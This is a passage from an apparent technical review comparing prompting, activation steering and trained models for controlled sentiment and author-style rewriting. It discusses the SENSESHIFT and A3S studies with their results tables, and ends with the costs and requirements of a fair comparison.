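Prompting requires no training set or offset. The user gives a language model the sentence and describes the change. Tran and colleagues cite *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models* (Reif et al., 2022) for the finding that this can work "zero-shot", meaning without examples of the requested rewriting.

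The first prompted models were not always good at changing sentiment. In the 2024 experiment by Lai, Hangya and Fraser, the prompted Llama 3 8B was less accurate on Yelp than the trained rewriters above, although its accuracy was measured with a different classifier. Llama 3 8B is small by 2026 standards, so this result is a poor guide to how well prompting works now.

### SENSESHIFT: a requested degree of sentiment

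*SENSESHIFT* (Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues, August 2026) compares prompting, activation steering and trained models on a harder version of the problem. A system has to replace one sentence in a story or review with one that fits the surrounding text and has a specified sentiment, from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive).

Their own system is based on ModernBERT, a pretrained model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides.

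1. VADER, a rule-based sentiment scorer, rates every sentence in the training texts, and the researchers round the scores to the nearest tenth.
2. They put a marker with the rounded score in front of each sentence, hide 40% of the words and train ModernBERT to restore them. The markers always stay visible.
3. To replace a sentence, they change its marker to the target score and hide all its words. The model then fills them in one at a time, keeping several candidate sentences and choosing the most probable.

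This needs no human labels, because VADER supplies them automatically. But the model never sees the words of the sentence it replaces. If a review says "The soup was cold" and nothing else in it mentions soup, the new sentence could be about something else, such as parking. The main scores measure sentiment, fluency and fit with the surrounding text, so they are weak evidence of how well a system would do at sentiment transfer.

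Masoudian and colleagues used the method of Panickssery and colleagues to compute steering vectors from 10,000 pairs of strongly positive and strongly negative sentences, and varied the steering strength with the target score. They also fine-tuned ordinary language models with the same sentiment markers. The table shows results on stories. Error is the average distance between the requested score and VADER's score for the new sentence. Accuracy is the share of sentences in the correct class (positive, neutral or negative).

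| Method | Model | Average error | Correlation with target | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 | 0.15 | 37 |
| Activation steering | Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 | 0.18 | 39 |
| Fine-tuning with markers | Gemma 2 2B | 0.21 | 0.74 | 75 |
| Prompting | GPT-4o mini | 0.44 | 0.53 | 54 |
| Prompting | OSS-120B | 0.30 | 0.79 | 66 |
| SENSESHIFT | ModernBERT, 0.4B | 0.20 | 0.79 | 78 |

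Steering failed here, with a slightly larger average error than a program that ignored the targets and always wrote a neutral sentence would have. That program's error would be about 0.5 if the targets were spread evenly over the scale. On reviews, the steered Gemma did no better, with a correlation of 0.17. Fine-tuning worked on the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma, so the model can do this task.

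But this is only one implementation of steering. Braun and colleagues had shifted the sentiment of whole summaries smoothly with vectors computed from just 100 pairs of texts, and Hundia and colleagues had shown that results depend heavily on the choice of layer and strength. Controlling the sentiment of one sentence inside a longer text may also be harder than setting the tone of the whole text.

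The errors understate how well prompting worked. By correlation, OSS-120B, an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, followed the targets as closely as SENSESHIFT, and slightly more closely on reviews (0.74 against 0.71). It did worse on average error and accuracy, which depend on matching VADER's scale exactly. SENSESHIFT learned that scale in training, while a prompted model has to estimate the score VADER would give a sentence. Accuracy also rose with model size, and Masoudian and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models than those they tested may narrow the gap.

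Eight annotators compared SENSESHIFT with the fine-tuned Gemma on 100 texts. For sentiment, they preferred SENSESHIFT in 31% of cases and Gemma in 28%, a difference too small to show that either system is better. The two tied on fluency. The annotators did not rate the steered or prompted outputs.

### Steering towards an author's style

The September study by Tran and colleagues is more favourable to steering, and it tests actual rewriting, because the prompt includes the source text. Their method, A3S, starts from a sample of the target author's writing and four features: tone, perspective, structure and figurative language.

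1. A language model rewrites the sample four times for each feature, reversing only that feature. A funny text becomes serious, for example.
2. For each feature, the researchers subtract the average activations of the four rewrites from those of the original sample.
3. They merge the four resulting vectors, giving more weight to components that are large and consistent across features.
4. They add the merged vector while the model rewrites the source text, with a strength chosen separately for each text.

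Both sides of the subtraction have the same content, as in Contrastive Activation Addition. Tran and colleagues compared A3S with four ways of prompting, two simpler steering methods and TinyStyler, a small model trained to imitate authors. The table shows some of the results for Reddit posts. All the methods except TinyStyler used Qwen3-4B. Style match and similarity to the source are scores from text-comparison models, and higher is better for both.

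| Method | Style match | Similarity to source | Output length ÷ source length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the author's sample | 0.737 | 0.607 | 14.3 |
| Prompt with a description of the author's style | 0.533 | 0.796 | 25.6 |
| Single vector (Konen and colleagues' method) | 0.512 | 0.729 | 2.2 |
| Single vector from styled and neutral text | 0.655 | 0.770 | 1.6 |
| A3S | 0.678 | 0.821 | 1.3 |
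| TinyStyler | 0.788 | 0.735 | 4.4 |

The first prompt got a high style score by copying from the author's sample. A3S kept the most meaning and matched the style better than the other prompt and both single vectors. TinyStyler had a higher style score, but its outputs were more than four times as long as the source, which gives the scoring model more text to match. For the human evaluation, the researchers picked the 70 shortest posts to save the annotators reading time. In 210 judgements, people preferred A3S in 114 and TinyStyler in 71, with 25 ties.

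The examples also show that steering can lose some of the original sentence's content. In one original, the football manager Mourinho still sees a role for Rooney at the club. In the rewrite, Rooney's supposed availability is "soooo wrong lol" and Mourinho is not mentioned.

Prompts are at a disadvantage in this test because an author's style is hard to put into words, whereas sentiment takes only one word to describe. The closest comparison in the study is formality, which is also a single attribute. When Llama 3.2 3B had to make informal sentences formal, A3S scored 0.568 on the best-known style measure in the study and a descriptive prompt scored 0.623. The prompt also kept more of the meaning (0.600 against 0.497). A3S did better on another style measure, and also when the task was to make formal sentences informal. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, rated A3S above TinyStyler in 50% of the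 formality comparisons and below it in 45%. The large advantage of steering thus seems to depend on the style having several features.

### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

The methods differ in what they need, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better method for a given purpose.

| Method | Sentiment labels | Training for the task | Work for each new sentence | Access to the model |
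|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained rewriters | hundreds of thousands of sentences | yes | usually one rewrite | weights, for training |
| DAAE with an offset | about 200 sentences | on unlabelled reviews | one encoding and decoding | representation |
| Vectors extracted from GPT-2 | 20–200 sentences | none | up to 500 search steps | hidden states and gradients |
| Activation steering | from one pair of prompts to thousands of pairs | none | one generation, more if tuning the strength | hidden states |
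| Prompting | none from the user | none | one generation | text only |

**Labels.** The table counts only the labels used in the method itself. B-GST also uses its sentiment classifier during rewriting, to choose the most convincing of five candidates. Prompting needs no labels from the user, but the model's training may have included labelled reviews or examples of this task.

Training a rewriter takes a lot of compute, but using it afterwards takes little. Extracted vectors take little compute to set up but more for each rewrite, and A3S falls between the two. In one test, the first rewrite for a new author required reading about 348,000 tokens, mostly to build the vector, compared with about 8,000 for a descriptive prompt. Later rewrites for the same author reuse the vector, but finding a suitable strength still takes several generations.

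Steering and extraction need a model whose hidden states the user can change. For a commercial model available only through a text interface, prompting may be the only one of these methods a user can apply. Comparing a steered small model with a prompted large one is therefore useful in practice, but only a comparison on the same model can show whether steering itself is better than prompting.

All systems should rewrite the same sentences, and their outputs should be scored with the same classifier and BLEU implementation. If the test set is public, prompted models may have seen its sentences and human rewrites in training. Using new reviews would avoid this problem.

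Comparing systems at equal accuracy requires an adjustable setting. An offset has its multiplier λ, and Delete and Retrieve has a threshold that can be raised, without retraining, to delete fewer phrases. The degree of sentiment is harder to control with a prompt. When Masoudian and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for "positive" and "very positive" story endings, the two sets received nearly the same sentiment scores from VADER.

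By these standards, there is a strong case against using vector arithmetic for practical rewriting. Rewriters trained on a large labelled collection keep much more of the sentence at the same accuracy. Without labels, writing a prompt is easier than computing an offset, and a capable model can use the context to decide whether "cold" is a complaint. An offset may still be useful when the user has a few examples but can't describe the change well, or wants to adjust how strong the change is. However, the offset's strength has to suit the individual text. In Tran and colleagues' tests of Konen and colleagues' type of vector, choosing the strength separately for each text raised the similarity to the source from 0.485 to 0.720 and barely changed the style score.

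Vector arithmetic is also useful for studying how a model represents an attribute, even if other methods rewrite text better. Tran and colleagues found that the vectors for different features of an author's style pointed in broadly similar directions. After they removed this shared direction, 60% of the vector pairs pointed partly in opposite directions. Steering with only what remained of the vectors moved the text away from the author's style, but adding it to the shared direction improved the match. A prompt can produce a convincing imitation of the author without revealing this structure.
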